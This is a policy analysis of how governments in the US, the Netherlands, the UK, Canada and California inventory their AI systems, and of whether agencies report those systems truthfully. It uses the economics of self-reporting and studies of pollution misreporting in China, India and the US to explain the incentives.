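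GAO had raised the inventory problem in a 2022 public report, from which it had to omit material the department considered sensitive. It recommended that the department plan how to compile a complete list of its AI. The department agreed, but by November 2023 it had not fully carried out the report's recommendations. In its 2026 review, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to implement earlier AI recommendations, which suggests that GAO no longer expected persuasion to be enough.

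Secrecy also removes the informal checks that work on civilian agencies. FedScoop could spot Homeland Security's downgrades because it had two public versions of the same inventory. Nobody outside government can make that comparison for the Defense Department.

Congress has required inspectors general to audit AI in intelligence work, which is also outside the public inventories. In December 2024, the Energy Department's inspector general published an audit of that department's intelligence activities, DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), whose title states its conclusion.

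## AI registers in other governments

Agencies in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada and California also leave AI systems off their official lists. Auditors, researchers or journalists found missing systems each time they compared one of these lists with other evidence. These comparisons rarely show what share of reportable systems an official list covers, because the outside lists usually include systems that agencies did not have to report.

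### The Dutch auditor's count

Dutch government bodies describe their algorithms in a public register that opened in 2022. No national law requires this, but the ministries promised parliament they would register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025.

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organizations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried out in the past five years. All 70 answered, listing 433 systems, of which only 22 (5%) were in the public register (*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 2024).

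The 5% figure understates compliance. Only 120 of the 433 systems were in use, and most of the others were experiments, many of which had already ended. If all 22 registered systems were among the 120, the register covered 18% of the systems in use. The ministries' deadline was also more than a year away, and the rules did not require an entry for every system.

Still, the organizations listed hundreds of systems once an auditor asked. Many of the register's gaps therefore came from a failure to publish, which better searching alone would not have fixed.

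The auditor's list of 433 AI systems was also self-reported. The court followed up on blank fields but did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. The list left out military AI and chatbots that staff used on their own accounts. One organization warned that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so an agency can buy it without knowing. The true number of systems was probably higher.

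Here too, agencies have a reason to choose a low risk label, because the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems but no further duties for minimal-risk ones. The court found that, of the 287 systems in use or under trial, organizations rated 30 as high-risk and 155 as minimal-risk, and could not classify 42. Three organizations rated their fingerprint-matching systems as minimal, limited and high risk respectively. All three ratings may have been correct, because the Act classifies a system by its use, but the court did not check them. The organizations had made no risk assessment for a third of the high-risk systems.

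The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This gives agencies more time to decide how to label their systems, but it also delays the penalty for labeling them incorrectly.

### How the Dutch ministries cleared their backlog

In May 2026 the Dutch government reported that every ministry had finished registering its high-risk AI. The figures in Rijksoverheid's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, its annual report on its own operations, make this look less tidy. Only three groups of ministries had high-risk systems still to register at the end of 2024:

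| Ministries | Still to register, end of 2024 | Registered in 2025 | Still to register, end of 2025 | Left the backlog without an entry (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and migration | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Education | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Economic affairs, climate and agriculture | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The last column is calculated from the other three. At least eight of the fifteen systems left the backlog without entering the register that year. The ministries may have retired them, relabeled them or found that they had counted them by mistake.

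A reporting mistake seems likely in the education ministry's case. In July 2025 the ministry told parliament that it had identified no high-risk AI, and that an earlier report had wrongly counted one of its registered algorithms as high-risk. But Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2025) also mentions autonomous bodies in the education sector that use or are developing high-risk or otherwise significant algorithms. These bodies must register their own algorithms, so some of the six systems may have moved from the ministry's list to theirs.

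The government's progress figures leave out autonomous bodies and the police. In the 2024 count, the police had 23 of the 120 AI systems in use and the employee insurance agency, an autonomous body, had 10, together more than a quarter of the total.

The ministries' second target covers "impactful" algorithms, meaning those with direct legal consequences for citizens. They registered 160 of these in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before, and had 90 left to register. Finance had 160 outstanding at the end of 2024 and registered 123 over the next year but still had 62 left, so it must have found at least 25 more. Education's backlog fell from 100 to 10, though it registered no new algorithms in this category. The ministry had warned that its numbers were first estimates, which may explain much of the drop.

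These figures don't show whether the ministries found all their systems. The interior ministry has asked the government's internal audit service to test the register's quality and completeness, according to the ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The register, which includes entries from local governments, grew from 675 algorithms to 1,000 in the first eight months of 2025.

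### What the Dutch auditors found inside the algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit had already examined some algorithms directly. In 2021 it published an audit framework in *Understanding algorithms* and tried it out on three algorithms. A year later it audited nine algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements.

Many of the faults were mundane. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that six of the nine organizations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The agencies that award housing benefits and assess state pension applications were among those with weak controls. An unauthorized user could corrupt the data behind someone's benefits, and a register entry would not show it. The system that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive met all the requirements.

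Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government. But the auditors learned things about these nine that they could not have learned about any of the 433 from their 2024 survey.

A 2025 evaluation found that some of the human rights assessments Dutch agencies carry out on algorithms went much deeper than others, according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026).

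### The British transparency standard

Since February 2024, the United Kingdom has required government departments to publish records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The minister Clark told parliament that the requirement also covers other public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*). It applies to tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact directly with people. The requirement is government policy without a statutory basis.

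Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the official website by January 2025, according to Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025). At a committee hearing that month, Sarah Munby, the responsible department's top official, conceded that there was "more to do on transparency", Computer Weekly reported.

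The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had been keeping its own register, compiled from freedom of information requests, official documents and other public sources. When it launched in February 2023, the register listed more than 40 tools, including a Home Office system for identifying suspected sham marriages. The government's website held fewer nearly two years later. The two lists differ in scope, so comparing their lengths does not give a coverage rate. It is still notable that a small charity without access to departments' internal records could compile the longer list.

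The official register has since grown, though ministers gave different figures for its size. Clark put it at more than 70 records in July 2025, but four months later another minister, Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, put it at more than 36. The lower figure may have been out of date, since it is close to the January total. If Clark's figure was right, the register more than doubled in the six months after the committee's hearing.

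The department has delayed other reforms. In May 2026 it told the committee that it had pushed back most of its deadlines for carrying out the committee's AI recommendations to autumn 2026 or later, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

### Canada's published assessments

Canada's federal government asks its departments for more detail than the US or British governments do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, with compliance required from April 2020. A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it uses an automated decision system, and must publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores the system from level I to level IV. Systems with higher scores need stronger safeguards, so the department answering the questions has a reason to keep the score low.

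In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published an independent register of 303 automated tools in the Canadian government. Departments had published just 18 impact assessments.

The 18 assessments amount to 6% of the 303 tools, but the directive did not cover all of those tools. It applied only to systems used in administrative decisions, and it exempted those that departments had developed or bought before April 2020. The count of 303 also includes trials and abandoned tools. To calculate a coverage rate, someone would have to determine which of the 303 tools needed an assessment.

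In November 2025, the government launched a central register of more than 400 AI systems. Officials built the first version largely from information that departments had already supplied for other purposes, such as answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. A central office thus found many more systems in existing paperwork than departments had described in five years of published assessments. However, the entries are much shorter than an impact assessment, and any system that never appeared in the paperwork would still be missing.

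### California's empty inventory

California has a stricter law than any of these governments, but it has produced the least disclosure. A 2023 statute required the state's technology department to inventory high-risk automated decision systems by September 2024, and state agencies reported that they had none. The definition covers systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about employment, health care and criminal justice.

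In 2025 the news organization CalMatters compared that answer with systems already publicly known. The state prison system used automated scores to estimate how likely prisoners were to reoffend. The unemployment agency had used software that scored claims for fraud. Around the end of 2020 the agency suspended payments on 1.1 million claims, and the state's legislative analyst later found that about 600,000 of them were legitimate.

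The technology department replied that it relied on agencies to report accurately, which means that nobody was checking their answers. Its chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said that even when the department could see a contract, it did not know whether or how the agency was using the system.

The unemployment agency might have had a defense, because it no longer had to list its fraud scores if it had stopped using them by 2024. Leaving out the prison scores is harder to justify. Prison staff make the final decisions, but California's definition includes systems that merely assist them, so it is much harder to argue that the scores are exempt than it would be under the federal "principal basis" test.

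One confirmed omission disproves an answer of "none" but does not show how many systems are missing. The total also cannot be estimated from the overlap between two lists, because an empty list shares no entries with any other.

### A second look at New York City's employers

New York City's hiring algorithm law applies to employers, but it provides an unusually clear test of a regulator that relies on complaints. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and it received two in the first two years.

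The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that they had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real, the department had missed at least 16.

Some of the apparent violations may not have been real, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and auditors can't always tell from a company's website how it uses its software. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Those who wanted to complain could also have trouble reaching the department, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never got there.

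### What goes with better coverage

A legal duty to register has done little on its own. California had a statute and a deadline but received an empty list. Dutch ministries registered about 250 impactful algorithms in two years without a national law requiring it. In September 2025 the Dutch interior ministry told parliament that it did not yet see a case for requiring registration by law, but said complete and accurate registration depends on solid oversight.

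Deadlines seem to work better when the government publishes how much is left to register. The Dutch ministries reported clearing their high-risk backlog by the agreed date, but they still had impactful algorithms to register, and many ministries had set themselves later deadlines for these. This is only weak evidence for deadlines, because the ministries had just 15 high-risk systems to deal with, compared with more than 300 impactful algorithms.

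A central editor can help by collecting entries itself or by supporting agencies with theirs. Canada's central office could collect entries without waiting for each department to write one. The Dutch justice and migration ministries have a project group that also supports independent regulators with their entries on request, according to Struycken, the state secretary for justice. Those ministries registered six of the eight high-risk systems added in 2025. California's technology department was also a central office, but it relied on whatever agencies sent and so had little to edit.

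Of these measures, outside counts have the best record. The Dutch auditor's count came before the large increase in registrations in 2025, and the British register more than doubled after the parliamentary hearing. Outside scrutiny may not have caused either increase, since the Dutch parliament had been demanding more entries for years and British departments were already preparing theirs. But an outside count can reveal when an agency has met a legal duty or a deadline by shortening its own list of what remains to be registered, which only someone with a separate list is likely to notice.

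## What makes truthful reporting worthwhile for an agency

An agency that reports a risky AI system takes on work it could avoid by leaving the system off its list or giving it a lower risk label. Reporting honestly is worthwhile for the agency only if hiding the system would probably leave it worse off. Economists analyzed this choice for polluters and other offenders in the 1990s. They assumed that offenders pay a penalty, but a federal agency pays no fine for misreporting its AI.

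### The condition for telling the truth

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that because catching every offender costs too much, the authorities should catch some of them and set higher penalties to compensate. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine would deter someone indifferent to risk as much as a certain fine of $100.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, gave the offender another option, which is to report the offense and pay a smaller, certain penalty. The offender will do so if:

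cost of reporting ≤ chance of discovery × loss if discovered

Suppose the fictional Farm Relief Agency would have to spend $200,000 on safeguards if it labeled its fraud detector, Claim Screener, as high-impact. If it chooses a lower label, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out. Truthful reporting is then financially worthwhile only if discovery would cost the agency at least $4 million ($200,000 ÷ 0.05). If discovery would cost only $1 million, the lower label costs the agency $50,000 on average and saves it $200,000.

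The same condition gives the chance of discovery needed for a given loss. If the loss is $1 million, the chance needed is $200,000 ÷ $1 million, or 20%. *Optimal Monitoring to Implement Clean Technologies When Pollution Is Random* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2007) derives an equivalent threshold for firms that pay tax on the pollution they report. If the tax is $1 a unit and the penalty is $5 for each unreported unit, the regulator has to inspect at least 20% of suspiciously low reports.

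A 5% chance of discovery may be realistic for federal AI. If auditors looked closely at five of the government's 450 or so high-impact systems each year, a given system would have about a 5% chance of an audit over five years. Leaks, journalists and lawsuits would raise the chance of discovery. But audits can miss wrong labels, so even if auditors examined one system in ten, the chance of discovery would be only 5% if their desk reviews caught half of the wrong labels.

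Stricter safeguards make the condition harder to meet. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* describes this as a trade-off between deterring pollution and getting firms to report it truthfully. If the safeguards for Claim Screener cost $400,000 instead of $200,000, the loss needed to keep the agency honest would double to $8 million. This means OMB should check labels more often when it adds requirements, not that safeguards should be weak.

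### Why reports cannot replace inspections

Self-reports can still save inspectors a lot of work. Suppose an inspector would normally check 10 of 100 systems at random. If the owners of 30 systems admit to problems, the inspector can check seven of the other 70, which is still 10%, without making concealment any safer. But if the inspector stops checking in response to the confessions, the chance of discovery falls to zero and the owners lose their reason to confess. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best inspection rate is always above zero.

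Even the savings from self-reporting aren't guaranteed. Malik studied the question independently in 1993 and, according to Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, found that self-reporting does not necessarily make regulation cheaper when penalties are costly to collect and inspectors make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell similarly acknowledge that self-reporting can add administrative costs, since the authorities have to process a payment from everyone who confesses.

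Their model also suggests that inspectors should check people who report no harm most often, and those who admit to the most serious harm least often or not at all. For AI inventories, that would mean concentrating on agencies that report no AI and on systems labeled "not high-impact". Federal auditors have often done the opposite. In its 2023 audit, GAO accepted the Small Business Administration's statement that it had no AI, and for its generative AI report, GAO selected agencies that had already disclosed using the technology. The search for missing tools at the Internal Revenue Service came closer to the model's approach.

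Auditors should still check agencies that admit to problems. Stranlund and Chavez (2000) point out in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement* that the advice not to inspect firms that report their own violations depends on treating compliance as all or nothing. A firm that can avoid inspection by admitting to a violation has a reason to report it as smaller than it is. An agency could similarly report that its safeguards are "in progress" when nobody has started on them.

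Kaplow and Shavell thought that penalty reductions for confessing were often too small in practice. Friesen (2000) reports in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing* that the Environmental Protection Agency offers reduced penalties to firms that voluntarily check their own compliance. OMB has no fine to reduce, so the closest equivalent is extra time. Vought removed the extensions that the 2024 rules allowed, so an agency no longer gets extra time by admitting that a safeguard is missing.

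### What an agency loses if someone finds out

Auditors who find a missing or mislabeled system usually recommend that the agency correct the record. If nothing else happens, the agency loses nothing by hiding the system, because it pays for the same $200,000 of safeguards, only later. Truthful reporting would then be worthwhile only if discovery were certain. To deter agencies from hiding systems, getting caught has to bring some further loss.

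Embarrassment is the most common incentive to report truthfully, and it sometimes works. Homeland Security restored deleted entries after a researcher asked about them. But in September 2026, after GAO and Congress had both criticized the Small Business Administration, its inspector general found that it still needed an AI governance board, a generative AI strategy and better risk classifications, FedScoop reported. Publicity can also discourage honest reporting, because a department that publishes less gives its critics less to work with. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, for example, based their criticism of Homeland Security on the inventory it had published.

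Congressional hearings are harder to ignore because a senior official has to answer in public. A hearing may have helped the British register grow. A committee has time for only a few hearings, so most agencies can expect to avoid one.

Budget cuts could hurt more, but they are hard to target. Most agencies did not specifically request AI funding for 2025, so Congress had no obvious item to cut. A general cut might also eliminate the staff who compile the agency's inventory.

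On paper, the strongest deterrent is having to switch the system off. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must "cease or pause" high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements. Losing a tool that thousands of employees rely on could easily cost more than $4 million. But the agency itself decides whether the system is high-impact and whether it complies. The agencies that told FedScoop they had paused or removed systems in 2026 described these as their own decisions.

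Lawsuits are slow and unpredictable, but they can be expensive for an agency. Several lawsuits over immigration AI have sought records, so they do more to raise the chance that misreporting is discovered than to raise the agency's loss if it is. A farmer who sued over a refused claim might be a greater threat to the Farm Relief Agency, since a court could order it to pay the claim and to reveal how Claim Screener works.

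These losses encourage truthful reporting only if they also affect the person who fills in the form. A manager who expects to change jobs next year has little to fear from an audit three years away. By the time GAO asked the Small Business Administration about its unpublished 2024 inventory, the staff responsible had left.

### Evidence from public power plants and water utilities

Many public and private facilities do the same work under the same environmental laws, so comparing them can test whether public bodies respond to penalties differently from private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities from 2010 to 2013.

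They expected public facilities to violate the rules more often. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to win political support for higher spending. Fines are also a weaker threat because they fall on the same public that the regulator is trying to protect, and a regulator can't realistically shut down the US Navy. Public bodies may also have powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam before Congress exempted the dam.

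The results mostly fit these expectations. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for differences such as size, past violations, and local income and unemployment:

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any air pollution noncompliance | 9% higher | Yes |
| Serious air pollution violations | 20% higher | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% higher | Yes |
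| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% higher | Yes |
| Any sanction for air pollution noncompliance | 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty for air pollution noncompliance | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over drinking water violations | 3% less likely | No |

The gap in monitoring violations is the most relevant to AI inventories. A water utility commits a monitoring violation when it fails to take enough samples, analyze them properly or report the results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better measure of management than health violations, which can result from a polluted river the utility doesn't control. The true gaps could be larger than the table shows, because states underreport drinking water violations to the federal government and may be more lenient with public utilities.

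The evidence on punishment is weaker, since only the gap in air pollution fines is clearly larger than chance would explain. The gaps in air pollution violations also lost statistical significance when Konisky and Teodoro included all types of large facilities instead of just power plants and hospitals. Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

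Most of the public facilities were local. Only 15 of the 346 public power plants belonged to the federal government, so the study provides little evidence about how federal departments behave. But the incentives for federal AI reporting are probably weaker than the ones Konisky and Teodoro studied. Environmental regulators can at least fine a city's power plant, and they usually belong to a different government from the one that runs the plant. OMB and the departments it oversees all answer to the same president.

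### Weak capacity and compliance on paper

Agencies can also misreport without choosing to. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the missing inventories of 2022 to a shortage of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague instructions. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60% who went into industry. They also cite a study of 22,000 regulations, which found that vacancies, thin staffing and heavy workloads hampered OMB's regulatory review office.

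Most chief AI officers also hold another senior post, which leaves them less time to question what other offices send them. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department IT official said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

The economic theory allows for honest ignorance. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, an agency manager might not know that a vendor has added AI to familiar software. Stranlund and Chavez report that the authorities in a Californian emissions trading program blamed the few violations on firms that didn't understand the procedures.

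But weak capacity can also give an agency a reason to conceal. If an office has nobody to review an AI system's decisions, honest reporting becomes more expensive because the office would have to hire reviewers. An official with this staffing problem might answer "yes" because the truthful answer would mean switching the system off. Relatedly, Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers lack capacity partly because it is hard for them to get money.

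Sociologists have a different explanation, that organizations create the offices and documents outsiders expect while their daily work continues much as before. Meyer and Rowan described this separation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that formal structures help an organization look legitimate even when they do little for its work. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman applied a similar idea to American employers. Civil rights law was vague about what compliance required, so employers set up equal opportunity offices and procedures that showed attention to the law, whether or not they changed who got hired.

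In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguish between adopting a policy without following it and following it faithfully without achieving its purpose. The Farm Relief Agency would be doing the first if it had an appeals procedure that nobody used, and the second if its staff tested Claim Screener every month on claims that were nothing like the real ones. Nobody has to be lying in either case. The compliance plans that agencies wrote in 2024, many of them in the wording of OMB's template, fit this account fairly well.

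### What the direction of the errors suggests

Agencies may also want to look innovative. An April 2025 fact sheet described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", MeriTalk reported, and an advocate has a reason to want a long list of projects. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors and calls for a different remedy:

| Explanation | Expected errors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
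| Calculation | Risky systems missing, labels too low, safeguards overstated | More checks, and a greater loss for concealment than for honesty |
| Weak capacity or vague rules | Mistakes in both directions | Clearer definitions, training and staff |
| Compliance on paper | Complete forms that bear little relation to practice | Checks on results, such as how appeals turn out |
| Wish to look innovative | Too many entries, especially harmless or unfinished projects | No credit for the number of entries, and someone other than AI's promoter in charge of the list |

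More than one of these can affect the same inventory. For example, an agency could pad its list with harmless research and leave out the system most likely to cause trouble, and the total might still look about right.

The errors GAO found in 2023 look mostly like confusion, although agencies may also have padded their lists with research to look innovative. Agencies downgraded some systems to lower risk near the April 2026 deadline, as we would expect if they were misreporting out of self-interest, but this is weak evidence because they had good reason to recheck their high-impact systems first. Agencies also openly reported unfinished safeguards before the deadline, which is some evidence against routine lying.

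An auditor who wants to separate these explanations should compare error rates, because raw counts can mislead. Suppose an agency has 1,000 systems, of which 120 are truly high-impact, and its staff mislabel 5% of each group at random. They will label 6 high-impact systems too low and 44 other systems too high. If the auditor instead found 25 errors in each direction, the staff would have mislabeled 21% of the high-impact systems and only 3% of the rest, even though the equal counts would look like innocent confusion.

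Even if most errors ran in one direction, that wouldn't prove that anyone was hiding anything. A busy official may choose "not high-impact" because it leaves fewer fields to fill in. Official guidance can also lead honest staff to choose it, as Kupor's narrow reading of the rules for hiring tools might.

OMB could learn more by running an experiment, as researchers did with pollution auditors in India. It could give one random group of offices clearer definitions and help with the form, and warn another that auditors would later check a sample of their labels. If the help fixed most of the errors, OMB should spend its money on training. If only the warning worked, it should spend more on audits. A warning might also make careless staff more careful, so OMB would need to check which labels changed. If the warned offices mostly raised the labels on systems they had used and understood for years,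 the old labels were probably not due to ignorance.

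## Pollution reports compared with independent measurements

Pollution is the best-studied case of self-reporting because other people can measure the emissions that polluters report. A regulator can put its own probe in a factory's chimney, and a plane carrying a methane sensor can fly over an oil field. Researchers have used such measurements to find out how inaccurate reports are when nobody checks them, and what makes them more accurate.

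### Chinese cities and their blue-sky days

Chinese cities offer the closest parallel to agencies reporting to OMB, because they measured their own air and reported the results up to the central government, which used them to judge local officials. A "blue-sky day" was one on which a city scored no more than 100 on an air pollution index. Between 2006 and 2010, blue-sky days could earn a city up to 20 points in its yearly environmental grade. A city got no points if blue-sky days made up less than 30% of the year, all 20 if they made up more than 85%, and a proportional score in between. Each extra blue-sky day in that range was worth about a tenth of a point. Officials' chances of promotion depended partly on meeting such targets.

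Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined ten years of confidential daily data from 113 cities. They had no independent readings for most of these cities, so they looked for a pattern that honest reporting shouldn't produce. Wind and traffic vary too much for a city to control its air precisely, so it should have about as many days just above the cut-off as just below it. If officials slightly lower the readings that are just over the cut-off, the data will show too few days just above it and too many just below.

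In 61 cities, or 55%, the break at the cut-off for inhalable particles (PM10) was too sharp to attribute to chance. With this many tests, five or six cities that reported accurately might still have failed by chance. Ghanem and Zhang found no similar evidence for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue. Suspicious PM10 readings were more common on clear days, when the public would have had trouble noticing that pollution was slightly understated.

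Some cities improved their figures honestly, for example by temporarily closing factories. That would produce more days below the cut-off, but it shouldn't produce a sudden break exactly there. The test can also miss cheating, because a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading wouldn't create a break. The 55% is therefore the share of cities with suspicious figures, and gives little indication of how much pollution they hid.

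### What happened when the readings went straight to Beijing

Independent measurements helped end this system. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly pollution readings on Twitter. They typically showed more pollution than the official figures, and people began to doubt the government's numbers. A later analysis of five cities found statistically significant differences between readings from local government stations and those from US embassies and consulates, according to RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China*.

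Local offices used to collect the pollution data and pass them on with no outside validation, so they could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. The central government then had monitoring stations send their readings to it automatically, in real time, and published them every hour.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after 654 stations in 123 cities switched to automated monitoring. Air quality should change little from one day to the next, so a sudden jump points to a change in reporting. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average level recorded after the switch, and stayed higher over the following year.

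The researchers could rule out the most obvious innocent explanations. The stations kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from the US consulates did not jump at the switch. Some cities might have switched before their deadline, on a date that hid their earlier underreporting, but the jump in reported pollution was even larger in cities that waited for the deadline.

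The size of the jump varied widely between cities. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate it separately for 74 cities. It was statistically clear in 33 and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Many of the other cities may have been reporting honestly all along. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer ones, but the two studies measured different things. A city can slightly alter many readings that narrowly miss the cut-off, which produces a sharp break there but only a small jump when the manipulation stops.

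Automation also shifted some of the cheating to tampering with sensors. Police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotaging air-quality detectors, including by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). China's top court and prosecutors then made such tampering a crime.

OMB is in roughly the same position as the Chinese central government was before the switch, because it receives answers from the offices it supervises but not the underlying evidence. US agencies have a weaker motive to cheat, though, because they don't earn points for each AI system they mark as safe.

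### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Until 2009, every factory chose and paid its own auditor. Officially, the regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit and ban an auditor who cheated.

An honest auditor would have struggled to stay in business. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. An auditor known for leniency could also expect more customers.

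Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not offer more for a better result.
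- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks. Auditors knew the odds of one but not when it would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

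Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This made it possible to compare reports with independent readings under both systems. The percentages below follow from the study's estimates for eight air and water pollutants:

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: back-checks | New rules: auditors | New rules: back-checks |
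|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old rules, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the back-checks. The new rules cut that gap to about 5 points. The old reports were especially inaccurate for particles from boiler chimneys, with auditors reporting 7% of plants over the limit and the back-checks finding 59%.

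Random changes in a plant's pollution between an audit and a back-check would push readings in both directions, so they wouldn't explain why so many of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest auditors.

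The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of that difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters.

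The way the regulator punished plants probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it usually threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off. It rarely did either when a plant was slightly over the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had much more to fear from accurate reports than the others did. Federal agencies that misreport their AI face no comparable penalty, so better audits alone might improve their reports without improving their safeguards.

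The new rules also didn't get more plants to submit audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted none, similar to the rate under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were less likely to submit one. An agency's AI inventory could similarly describe the listed systems accurately but omit the worst one.

### Which part of the package worked

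The experiment can't fully resolve this, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately.

Linking pay to accuracy may have affected the reports. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the new rules, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Back-checks may also have had an effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those readings too. Neither comparison was randomized, so other changes could have contributed.

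The parts probably also depend on each other, so a government that copied only the cheapest one could not count on the same results. If the regulator had only raised pay, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. Back-checks would be weaker if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid less than the samples cost would have a reason to skip them.

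Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the whole package at about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent on cleaning up, and tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The long-run effects could be smaller than those in the two-year experiment, for example if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

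### American factories that report on themselves

US factories measure their own wastewater and report the results to regulators. *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement* (Magat and Viscusi, 1990) found that pulp and paper mills reported about 20% less pollution after an inspection and filed their reports more regularly. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine in the same industry reduced statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect, which is discouraging for a system like OMB's that has no fines.

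One weakness of these studies, which the Gujarat experiment avoided, is that the mills reported their own pollution. After a fine, a mill might clean its wastewater or just report that it's cleaner. A real improvement seems more likely because deliberately falsifying these reports is a crime, but the reports alone aren't enough to confirm it.

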